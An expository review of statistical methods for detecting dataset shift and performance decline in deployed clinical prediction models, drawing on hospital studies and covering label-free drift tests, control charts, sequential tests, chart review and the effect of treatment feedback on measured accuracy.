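People can notice a system's decline under better conditions. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment with about 150 people that included the missing comparison group. One group's system improved, another's got worse, and a third's stayed the same. When asked how the system had changed, people whose system had got worse gave lower ratings than the others.

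The difference was about half a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by their ratings is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.83 for telling improvement from no change. So the participants noticed improvement much more readily than decline, although decline is what they would need to notice to catch dataset shift.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. Its accuracy changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30%. After every ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. Their estimates followed the adviser's true accuracy with a lag and did not fully catch up.

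One of the learning rules that Strickland and colleagues compared shows why such learning is difficult:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much the latest case counts. If α is 0.1 and the accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the estimate falls to 77% on average after ten cases. But an estimate that responds this quickly also swings by about 10 points by chance, so a drop to 77% may not reflect a real change in accuracy. A smaller α makes the estimate steadier but slower to show a real drop. A doctor with four verified alerts a month, as in the earlier example, would take two and a half months to see ten cases.

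The students also saw the right answer after every decision, which clinicians usually don't. Without that feedback, users may not be able to tell a better model from a worse one. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), people searched for matches with a tool that ran on either of two models, one significantly more accurate than the other. They could not tell which was which, and relied on their impressions of accuracy.

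Some participants came to believe the model had changed. They scrolled through about two more results on average, but made about as many comparisons as before and spent about as long on each.

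## Tests of monitoring that does not need patient outcomes

Software can compare this month's patients with last year's before outcomes are known, and it can cover far more patients than any clinician sees. This label-free monitoring uses only a model's inputs and outputs, which the hospital already has.

An analyst chooses a reference period, ideally one in which the model worked well. The software then reduces each patient's data to a short list of numbers, because comparing thousands of pixels directly is hard. A two-sample test compares recent patients with those from the reference period. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. If the p-value is below a threshold, often 5%, the software raises an alarm.

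### What the test compares

Suppose four patients from last year each took 2 regular medicines, and four patients from this year took 1, 1, 3 and 3. The average is 2 in both years, so comparing the averages shows no change. But the average of the squares rises from 4 to 5.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea. It turns each patient's numbers, x, into a longer list of features, φ(x), averages every feature within each group, and measures the distance between the two lists of averages:

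MMD = ‖ average of φ(x) in the reference group − average of φ(x) in the recent group ‖

In the example, φ(x) is just x and x², and the distance is 1. The usual versions work with an infinitely long list of features, and their MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference in averages that any function from a certain family can produce.)

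To get a p-value, the software pools the patients, randomly splits them into two new groups many times, and counts how often the new groups differ at least as much as the original ones. There are 70 ways to split the eight patients into two groups of four, and 46 of them give a distance of 1 or more. The p-value is therefore 66%, so these eight patients provide no evidence of a change.

The black box shift estimator (BBSE) reduces the data before the test. It runs a prediction model on every patient and keeps only the outputs, so an X-ray becomes a handful of probabilities. Analysts can use these outputs to estimate how common the outcome has become, much like the earlier calculation from the alert rate. For monitoring, they can compare the outputs directly without this estimate, for example with MMD. If the model adds risk only for patients who take five or more medicines, all eight patients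 in the example have the same output, and this monitor finds no difference however many such patients it compares.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested this combination on the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model uses 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To choose the monitor, they corrupted data in known ways, such as adding random noise, and tried several methods on the corrupted data. BBSE followed by MMD worked best.

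| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients of a different sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals moved to academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals moved to community ones | No |
| Fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, at one hospital | Yes |
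| Fewer tests for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, at the same hospital | Yes |
| Upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19, all pandemic patients together | No |
| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of period matters. April 2020 fell during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. When the analysts pooled all the pandemic patients, the more ordinary weeks presumably masked the effect of those unusual ones. They chose 14 days for the shorter window partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

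The troponin result is surprising because a new troponin test is a standard example of dataset shift. But the monitor compared the model's outputs, and troponin was one of many inputs. If the model gave troponin little weight, the upgrade would have barely changed the outputs and done little harm. The study doesn't establish this, and the monitor may have lacked the power to detect a small change.

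The BNP and D-dimer shifts came from changes in how many tests doctors ordered. Unlike a new troponin test, which a laboratory announces, a drop in D-dimer orders comes with no announcement, so software could well find this kind of change before staff do.

Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to see whether the shifts were harmful. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases when BNP or D-dimer testing changed, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system when BNP testing changed. The paper calculates its margins of error from five training runs, so they understate the uncertainty by leaving out chance variation between patients. With so many diagnostic groups, some would also do worse by luck.

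### Updating the model after an alarm

The Toronto team also simulated what would happen if a hospital retrained the model after each alarm. They ran the monitor daily from March 2019 to August 2020, each time using the latest 14 days of data. Retraining after alarms worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best results came from a p-value threshold of 1%, tests on 1,000 hospital stays, and updates that used 60 days of data. Training for too long at each update made the model worse, because it overfitted to the new patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting).

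According to the paper, the updated model's AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of a model that was not updated. This is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly, the other would have scored only 0.56, barely better than chance, and nothing else in the study suggests such a large drop in performance. Updating plausibly helped, but not by this much. The team also seems to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months it used for the comparison, which would inflate the result.

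Updating the model also requires outcome labels, such as which patients died, even if the monitor that raised the alarm did not use them. When the outcome is rare or slow to appear, a hospital that gets an alarm in April might have to wait until summer for enough data to retrain the model.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared label-free monitoring with tracking a model's performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system near Toronto, and a model for detecting 14 findings. In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, rapidly became more frequent, and patients with other diseases came in less often.

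The model's average AUROC hardly changed. A monitor that combined the model's 14 outputs with 512 numbers summarising each image detected the first wave, and later its end, but with a delay. Kore and colleagues write that both changes were "obvious to human radiologists".

Performance tracking may not have failed here. If the model still recognised its 14 findings as well as before, the shift was real but harmless, and the steady AUROC was correct. But the AUROC could also have hidden a problem. The model had no category for COVID-19, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which a new disease could have made less reliable. Averages can hide losses as well. In a simulated shift between hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some individual findings were much more sensitive.

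A hospital that regularly checks labels can still use label-free monitoring to find out when the cases it checks no longer match its patients. Suppose it reviews the alerts of 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its past mix of patients, and that 8% of alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. If that mix has since reversed, the review will still give an error rate of 9.2%, while the true rate is 18.8%. Kore and colleagues describe a case of this kind (the numbers here are simplified). Monitoring the inputs would show the hospital that it needs to change its sample.

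### Alarms about harmless shifts

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that the size of a shift can be a poor indicator of its harm. They studied a model that classifies small images of tissue as tumour or normal. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, sites 4 and 5, each had a different scanner. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two sites, compared them with the reference images, and divided each shift score by the score for ordinary batches from the reference hospitals.

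| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift measured by MMD | about 25 times ordinary variation | about 25 times ordinary variation |
| Shift measured by Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of input shift would have set off an alarm at both sites, but the model got worse only at site 4. It did slightly better at site 5 than at the reference hospitals, even though the shift there was twice as large as at site 4 by one measure. Switching off the model whenever the inputs changed this much would have been the right decision at site 4 but a mistake at site 5.

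A stricter p-value threshold would not have helped, because it only reduces alarms that arise by chance, and both of these shifts were real. More data doesn't help either, since it lets the test detect even smaller harmless shifts. If the share of men among a hospital's patients rises from 50% to 52%, a test with 500 patients in each period will usually miss the change. With 10,000 in each period, the p-value will typically be about 0.5%, although the change would affect hardly any model.

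The last row of the table is Guan and Zhou's proposed remedy, an index of how far the model's probabilities p are from 50%:

confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

A prediction of 80% contributes 0.6 to the average, and one of 47% contributes 0.06. The index fell at site 4 and rose at site 5, which matches the changes in accuracy. But each site's 20 batches all came from one scanner, so this is evidence from two cases. An index unrelated to accuracy would move in the right direction at both sites one time in four. The batches were also half tumour and half normal, whereas in a working laboratory a change in the share of tumours could move the index by itself. A model can also be confident and wrong, as in Rainey and colleagues' experiment.

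In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built shifts that were harmless by design. The type of chest X-ray model they used turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, then combines these with fixed weights to produce its outputs. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out. For example, if an output were the first number minus the second, adding 1 to both would leave the output the same. The team made six such changes. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor of the outputs raised none.

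They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, and tested two models on each version. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm 97% of the time, and the output monitor 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 tests, so chance accounts for very few of the alarms on altered images.

The change in a model's average output predicted the increase in its Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) better than the internal numbers did. But a measure based on the internal numbers best predicted losses of AUROC, so the results do not support monitoring outputs alone. The two models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum the team had set in advance, though two better models showed the same contrast between harmless and relevant changes.

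Some alarms are neither false nor useful. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. They measured shift with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts patients into categories and adds up, over all of them,

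(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If chest pain rises from 10% to 20% of visits and everything else falls from 90% to 80%, the PSI is 0.08. By convention, a PSI of 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate shift and anything higher is a large one. The PSI for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters.

The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over those years, slightly higher than during training. But its calibration got worse, and its forecast of the number of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost nothing in training. Retraining every three or six months cut this error to between 4 and 4.5. There was therefore a real problem to detect, but a hospital can't use an alarm that is on for nearly six years to identify the worst quarter, which was the first of 2022.

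### Simpler checks

A hospital can detect many faults without a two-sample test. For example, it can count how often each input is missing. Guan and colleagues list default placeholders as a problem alongside empty fields. If the software fills every gap with a normal value, the count of missing fields stays at zero, so it is also worth checking whether a single value has become suspiciously common.

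Late data, which was associated with worse calibration in Kopanitsa's study, needs its own check. If blood results start arriving six hours after the model calculates its score, the month's results will still look normal in the database, even though the model didn't have them in time. Comparing the time of each measurement with the time it reached the model would reveal the delay.

Counting alerts is another simple check, and it would have caught the surge in alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2020. A plain count also rises when a hospital admits sicker patients, so Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, adjusted for age and sex. They used stored chest X-rays and two commercial AI products at two British hospital trusts. For each finding, their software keeps a running total. Suppose 20% of patients of a certain age and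 sex normally get a positive result, and the software is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise that to 33.3%. Each positive result adds ln(33.3/20), or about 0.51, and each negative one subtracts about 0.18. The total tends to fall if nothing has changed and to climb if the odds have doubled, and the software raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

The products' outputs were mostly stable, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method would catch a real failure. Another check flagged unusual images, most of which had correctable quality problems, but its threshold was set to flag nearly a tenth of the images whatever their quality. The team could report both checks for only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they collected the other trust's data too late. Several team members work for Newton's Tree, the company behind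 the platform.

Separate checks on each input can miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, a hospital might have as many patients over 80 as before, and as many with low blood pressure, but many more with both. Fernández-Narro and colleagues designed the *dashi* software for such cases. It compares whole distributions between months or hospitals on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It also draws a map on which similar months lie close together, so an analyst can see whether the data changed suddenly, gradually, or with the seasons. To keep the maps readable, the software compresses combinations of inputs into two or three dimensions, which loses some information.

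An analyst still has to work out what kind of shift has occurred, since the right repair depends on it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues automate part of this for images in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Their method uses the model's outputs and a separate summary of each image to try to tell whether a disease has become more or less common, the images themselves have changed, or both.

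### What label-free monitors miss

Label-free monitors are best at finding changes in equipment, record-keeping and the mix of patients, including changes that no clinician would see, such as the new laboratory kit at Clalit. They cannot detect a pure concept shift, because it leaves the model's inputs and outputs unchanged. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with 22 inputs in which the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

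Both moving and fixed reference periods have drawbacks. Kore and colleagues compared each month with a slightly earlier one, so their monitor reacted to the end of the first wave as well as its start. A moving reference like this may miss a slow drift, because each month resembles the one before. A fixed reference would detect the drift, but after a few years it may produce the permanent alarm that Williams and colleagues found.

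Reducing the data can also remove the part that has changed. Badea and colleagues kept only 64 combinations of their model's internal numbers. When they made changes outside those 64, the monitor raised no alarms in six attempts. They had chosen changes that did not affect the model's outputs, but a hospital could not assume the same of changes its monitor missed.

### Sample size and repeated tests

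General-purpose tests need many patients to detect a shift. In one experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a random sample of X-rays with X-rays of men. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half the sample. With 4,000, it fell below 5% once they replaced 40%. A large radiology service takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one might need months.

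If half the patients were initially men, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. Comparing the share of men before and after would detect that change with about 90 patients in each group. A targeted check can therefore be far more sensitive than a general one if someone, such as a clinician who has noticed the change, can say what to test.

Sensitivity also differs between patient groups. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected patients over 65 only at a 30% addition. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference and warn that such monitors may protect some groups better than others.

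Small samples can also produce too many alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran several monitors every day for 30 days on census data in which nothing had changed. With the PSI and a threshold of 0.2, the number of days with a false alarm depended heavily on how many people were in each day's batch:

| People per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
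| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

In a small batch, some categories are almost empty by chance, and the logarithm in the formula then makes the PSI large. A ward with 50 patients a day would get an alarm every day.

Repeated testing adds to the problem. A test with a 5% threshold gives about 18 false alarms a year if a hospital runs it daily. If the hospital tests 14 inputs separately and they vary independently, it will get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes real shifts harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same number with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence that the correction helps.

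Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control false alarms over time instead. Their monitor places imaginary bets that the data have changed. Before each new patient, it uses the earlier ones to choose a measurement that it expects to be higher than in the reference period. The return r is the new patient's measurement minus the reference average, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor's wealth M is then

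new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

If nothing has changed, r averages zero, so the wealth grows by about 1 per patient, and a false alarm at a wealth of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 patients on average. If the data have changed and the monitor has found the right measurement, the wealth multiplies and reaches 1,000 much faster. The guarantee is exact only for a very large reference group, but 30 reference cases were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, including data from an AI scribe in use at a clinic, monitors that learned what to measure detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measurement and the same rate of false alarms.

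This limits the alarms that arise by chance, but not the alarms about harmless shifts. The new scanner at site 5 would still set off the monitor, and the hospital would need some confirmed diagnoses to find out that the model was working well.

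## Tests of monitoring that uses patient outcomes

Once a hospital knows what happened to its patients, it can compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. This outcome-based monitoring can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which no test on inputs alone can do. It also doesn't raise an alarm when a shift, such as a new scanner, has no effect on the model's accuracy.

Getting suitable outcomes is the hard part. They can take months to arrive, and hospitals may confirm them only for the patients a model flagged. The treatment that follows an alert can also change them.

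### What to measure

A hospital needs to check both discrimination and calibration. The calibration slope that Kopanitsa tracked is b in this equation, which analysts fit to the predicted risks and the outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

For a perfectly calibrated model, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is positive, the model understates every risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a simulation in which the intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without retraining. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.321, a child whose predicted chance of admission is 20% has an actual chance of about 26%.

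Knowing whether the intercept or the slope has changed helps in choosing how to correct a model. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that correcting only the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when the slope was stable and current outcomes were scarce.

Published methods for monitoring clinical AI track calibration less often than discrimination. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications. Eleven described tracking discrimination, all with the AUROC, and only six described tracking calibration. Few of the publications gave reasons for their choice of measure, and only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic.

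A hospital also has to decide how much deterioration to tolerate. Dolin and colleagues propose two tests. One raises an alarm if performance is more than a set margin below its level before installation, and the other if performance is below a fixed minimum. A minimum sensitivity of 50%, for example, would have exposed the original Epic sepsis model, which was faulty from the start.

### Control charts and sequential tests

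Suppose the hospital in the earlier examples has 100 doctors, who together get 400 alerts a month, and 47% of the alerts are normally correct. A Shewhart control chart plots the percentage correct each month against two limits, usually set three standard errors above and below the normal value, which here are about 40% and 55%. A fall to 30% would almost certainly cross the lower limit in the first month, but a fall to 43% would cross it in about one month in twelve.

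An exponentially weighted moving average combines evidence from several months, for example by adding 80% of the old average to 20% of the latest figure. This average varies less by chance, so its limits can be closer together, at about 44.6% and 49.6%. It would typically detect the fall to 43% in about five months.

Repeated testing adds false alarms here too. If a hospital applies an ordinary 5% test to all its accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A sequential test keeps that chance fixed no matter how often the hospital tests.

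To test for a fall from 47% to 30%, the hospital starts with a score of 1. After each verified alert, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at the lower value, divided by its probability at the old one:

- For a false alert, the factor is 70.4% / 52.9% = 1.33.
- For a correct alert, the factor is 29.6% / 47.1% = 0.63.

If nothing has changed, the gains and losses balance (0.529 × 1.33 + 0.471 × 0.63 = 1), so the score always has an expected value of 1. Because the score also can't go below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every alert and raise an alarm at 20, with at most that chance of ever getting a false alarm. Eleven false alerts in a row would reach 20. If the share of correct alerts has fallen to 30%, an alarm takes about 50 alerts on average, or four days' worth.

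The test is slower if the model works well for a long time before it fails. After 100 alerts from an unchanged model, the score will typically be about 0.001, and the test will then need about 150 more alerts to detect the same fall. A cumulative sum chart avoids this by never letting the score drop below 1, so it reacts quickly whenever the change comes. However, it will eventually give a false alarm, and the hospital can only choose how rare false alarms are. Luis and colleagues kept a similar running total for their X-ray products, but without using patient outcomes.

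### Waiting for outcomes

For a few models, the labels arrive almost immediately. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* describes models that predict whether bacteria will resist an antibiotic, for which the standard laboratory result can arrive 24 hours later. The models' AUROC was falling within 6 to 12 months, and the researchers suggest retraining twice a year.

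For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the hospital in the example would need four days to collect 50 alerts and another 30 days to learn the last outcomes. A larger hospital would collect the alerts faster but would still wait 30 days for the last outcomes. This wait varies widely with the model's prediction horizon, which ranges from 24 hours to a year across Kopanitsa's and Clalit's models.

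The outcomes that have already come in are a biased sample, because a hospital learns of a death on the day it happens but can confirm that a patient survived 30 days only on day 30. Two weeks after a group of patients received their scores, the only confirmed outcomes are deaths. A fair comparison has to wait until the whole group has reached day 30.

Monitoring can sometimes use an earlier outcome in place of the one the model predicts. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to use deaths within 5 days to monitor a model that predicts deaths within 30. Dolin and colleagues mention 30-day readmissions as a substitute for 90-day ones, and billing codes and laboratory results as other substitutes. They warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time. For example, if a new treatment keeps dying patients alive for an extra week, 5-day mortality will fall but 30-day mortality may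 not.

### Outcomes confirmed only for flagged patients

Doctors order many diagnostic tests only when they suspect something, and an alert gives them a reason to. A hospital's database may therefore contain diagnostic test results for nearly every flagged patient but few of the others. If an analyst counts untested patients as healthy, the model will seem to miss almost no cases. The earlier example of sensitivity showed the same bias in one doctor's experience, and pooling records from 100 doctors doesn't remove it.

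One remedy is to review the charts of randomly chosen patients whom the model did not flag. Reviewers should not see the model's scores, since these could influence their judgement. In the original example, 20 of every 830 unflagged patients have the condition, or 2.4%. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, this rises to 40 of 850, or 4.7%. Detecting that increase takes about 430 charts, by the earlier formula. At ten minutes a chart, the review would take about 70 hours. A hospital could do this occasionally, but probably not every week for every model.

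Uneven sampling can reduce the number of charts to review. Missed cases are probably more common among patients who scored just below the threshold, so reviewers could read half of those charts and one in 50 of the rest. The analyst would then count each chart from the first group twice and each of the others 50 times, to represent all the unflagged patients. Dolin and colleagues suggest a related method, active labelling, which seeks outcomes for the patients whose predictions are least certain. But a model can make a confident, wrong prediction about a disease that was absent from its training data, so reviewers also need some charts with very low scores.

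Chart review can't find a diagnosis that nobody made. If a patient had pneumonia but no X-ray, the chart may mention only a cough. To measure sensitivity for such conditions, a hospital would have to offer the definitive test to a random sample of unflagged patients. That costs more than reading charts, and some tests carry risks.

### Using guesses to stretch a few labels

Another way to save labels is to let a second model guess the outcomes of most patients, then use a few confirmed outcomes to correct for its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a sequential test based on this idea. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

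error rate on unlabelled cases, by the guesses + (true error rate on labelled cases − error rate on the same cases, by the guesses)

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong about 12% of 1,500 unlabelled patients, based on the guesses. Among 100 patients with confirmed outcomes, the model's true error rate is 20%, but the rate based on the guesses is 15%. The guesses are 5 points too low, so the combined estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. Using only the labelled patients would give 20%. If the guesses track the true errors well, the combined estimate varies less by chance than the labelled-only estimate, because it uses the guesses to adjust for whether the 100 labelled patients happened to be unusually difficult.

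The method raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since installation exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however inaccurate the guesses are. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight given to the guesses according to how well those guesses have matched true errors so far. With a weight of zero, the method uses only the labelled cases.

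They tested it with one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step:

| Test | Error passes the tolerance | Alarm with guesses and labels | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions for a language model, with harder ones added | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The guesses therefore saved 30 to 40 labels, a modest gain. Better guesses helped more. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest guessing model and step 450 with the strongest. In the photograph test, a method that used no labels gave no alarm during the period studied. The experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted at most 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

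Averaging the error rate since installation could delay detection in a hospital. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the tolerance is 5 points, the average doesn't exceed 15% until another 1,000 steps have passed. Zhang and colleagues designed the test for persistent deterioration and point to other methods for sudden failures.

The guarantee holds for any guesses, provided the labelled cases come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Hospitals that confirm outcomes mainly for flagged patients don't meet this condition, so they would still need to get labels from random chart review.

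### When treatment changes the outcome

All of these methods take the recorded outcome as the correct answer. That works for many diagnostic models. If a biopsy shows that a tumour is malignant, later treatment doesn't change that result. But many models predict an event so that doctors can prevent it, and when the doctors succeed, these methods count the prediction as wrong.

Suppose a model gives 100 of every 1,000 patients a 40% risk of an event and the other 900 a 5% risk. Both figures are correct for patients who get usual care. The hospital then starts sending alerts for the high-risk patients, and doctors give them a treatment that prevents three-quarters of events.

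| Per 1,000 patients | Before alerts | With alerts and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 10 |
| Events among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The model is as good as before, and 30 patients have avoided an event because of it. But every measure of its performance has fallen sharply, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a severe concept shift.

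If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will undo the benefit. Only 10% of the high-risk patients in those records had an event, so the retrained model gives such patients a risk of 10%. If the threshold for an alert is 20%, their alerts and treatment stop, and the 30 events return. A model retrained on records from that period would put the risk at 40% again, and the alerts would resume. A hospital that retrained on a fixed schedule could alternate for years between a model that prevents these events and one that does not.

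Researchers have warned for some time that prediction models can lose accuracy because people use them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on this problem, including a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so. TREWS estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone, and nobody can observe that outcome in a patient who has had extra treatment.

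The problem can also affect a replacement model. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the third version, and may have acted on it, when researchers developed the fourth. Some patients in the new training data may therefore have avoided admission because of the old score.

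### How much accuracy retraining can cost

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects with 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury in the first five days. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the main results:

| Scenario | Loss |
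|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9 to 39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | 8 to 15% of specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | 1 to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

In the retraining scenario, the team held sensitivity at 90%, according to HealthDay. The lower specificity therefore means more false alarms for the same number of deaths correctly predicted.

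The second scenario is perhaps the most worrying, because the team that builds the new model may not know that it needs to account for the old one. Preventing kidney injury means that some patients who looked likely to die survive. A new model trained on their records then underestimates how likely such patients are to die without the intervention.

The size of the losses in these simulations depends on how often clinicians were assumed to act on a prediction and how much that helped. Still, the losses show that retraining, the usual remedy for dataset shift, can make a model worse. Williams and colleagues found that regular retraining reduced errors in forecasting hospital beds, and weekly retraining improved calibration in the paediatric study. But these results came from simulations on stored records, in which nobody treated patients differently because of the model's predictions, so they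 can't show whether retraining would still help once doctors act on those predictions.

Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* An analyst could then exclude those patients when testing the model, but if doctors treat nearly every flagged patient, hardly any high-risk patients remain. The few left untreated may also be unusual, for example because a doctor could see that they were already recovering.

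### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can also make its own predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies, as predicted. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it gives the next similar patient an even lower chance.

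Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can do this kind of harm without any loss of AUROC. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It treats only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. If the two groups are equally large and everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20% and the AUROC rises to 0.71, because the groups' survival rates now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found AUROC increases of more than 0.1 from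 harmful policies in simulations, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

The model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived, so a calibration check would reveal a discrepancy. But sicker patients could produce the same discrepancy. Good calibration isn't always reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed anyone's chance of the outcome. Either doctors kept treatment the same, or they changed it only for patients whom the treatment neither helps nor harms.

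To interpret a change in AUROC, we need to know how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced. If nobody used to get a preventive treatment and high-risk patients now do, a fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit. If everybody used to get it and only high-risk patients now do, a fall is a sign of harm, because low-risk patients now have events that the treatment used to prevent. These rules assume a single yes-or-no input and an unchanged mix of patients, so they don't help much when dataset shift happens at the same time.

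In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking patients' health as well as the model's accuracy. Deaths and complications matter more to patients than an AUROC does. But if deaths rise after a hospital installs a model, the rise alone doesn't show whether the model caused it, since staffing, treatments and patients may also have changed.

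### Withholding the score from some patients

A hospital can run a model silently, with its predictions hidden from doctors, to measure its accuracy before its predictions can affect treatment. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* describes a plan to do this for patients with heart failure. According to the plan, such a study can't estimate how performance will change once doctors see the predictions. A silent run also ends when the hospital turns on the alerts, so it can't detect later shifts.

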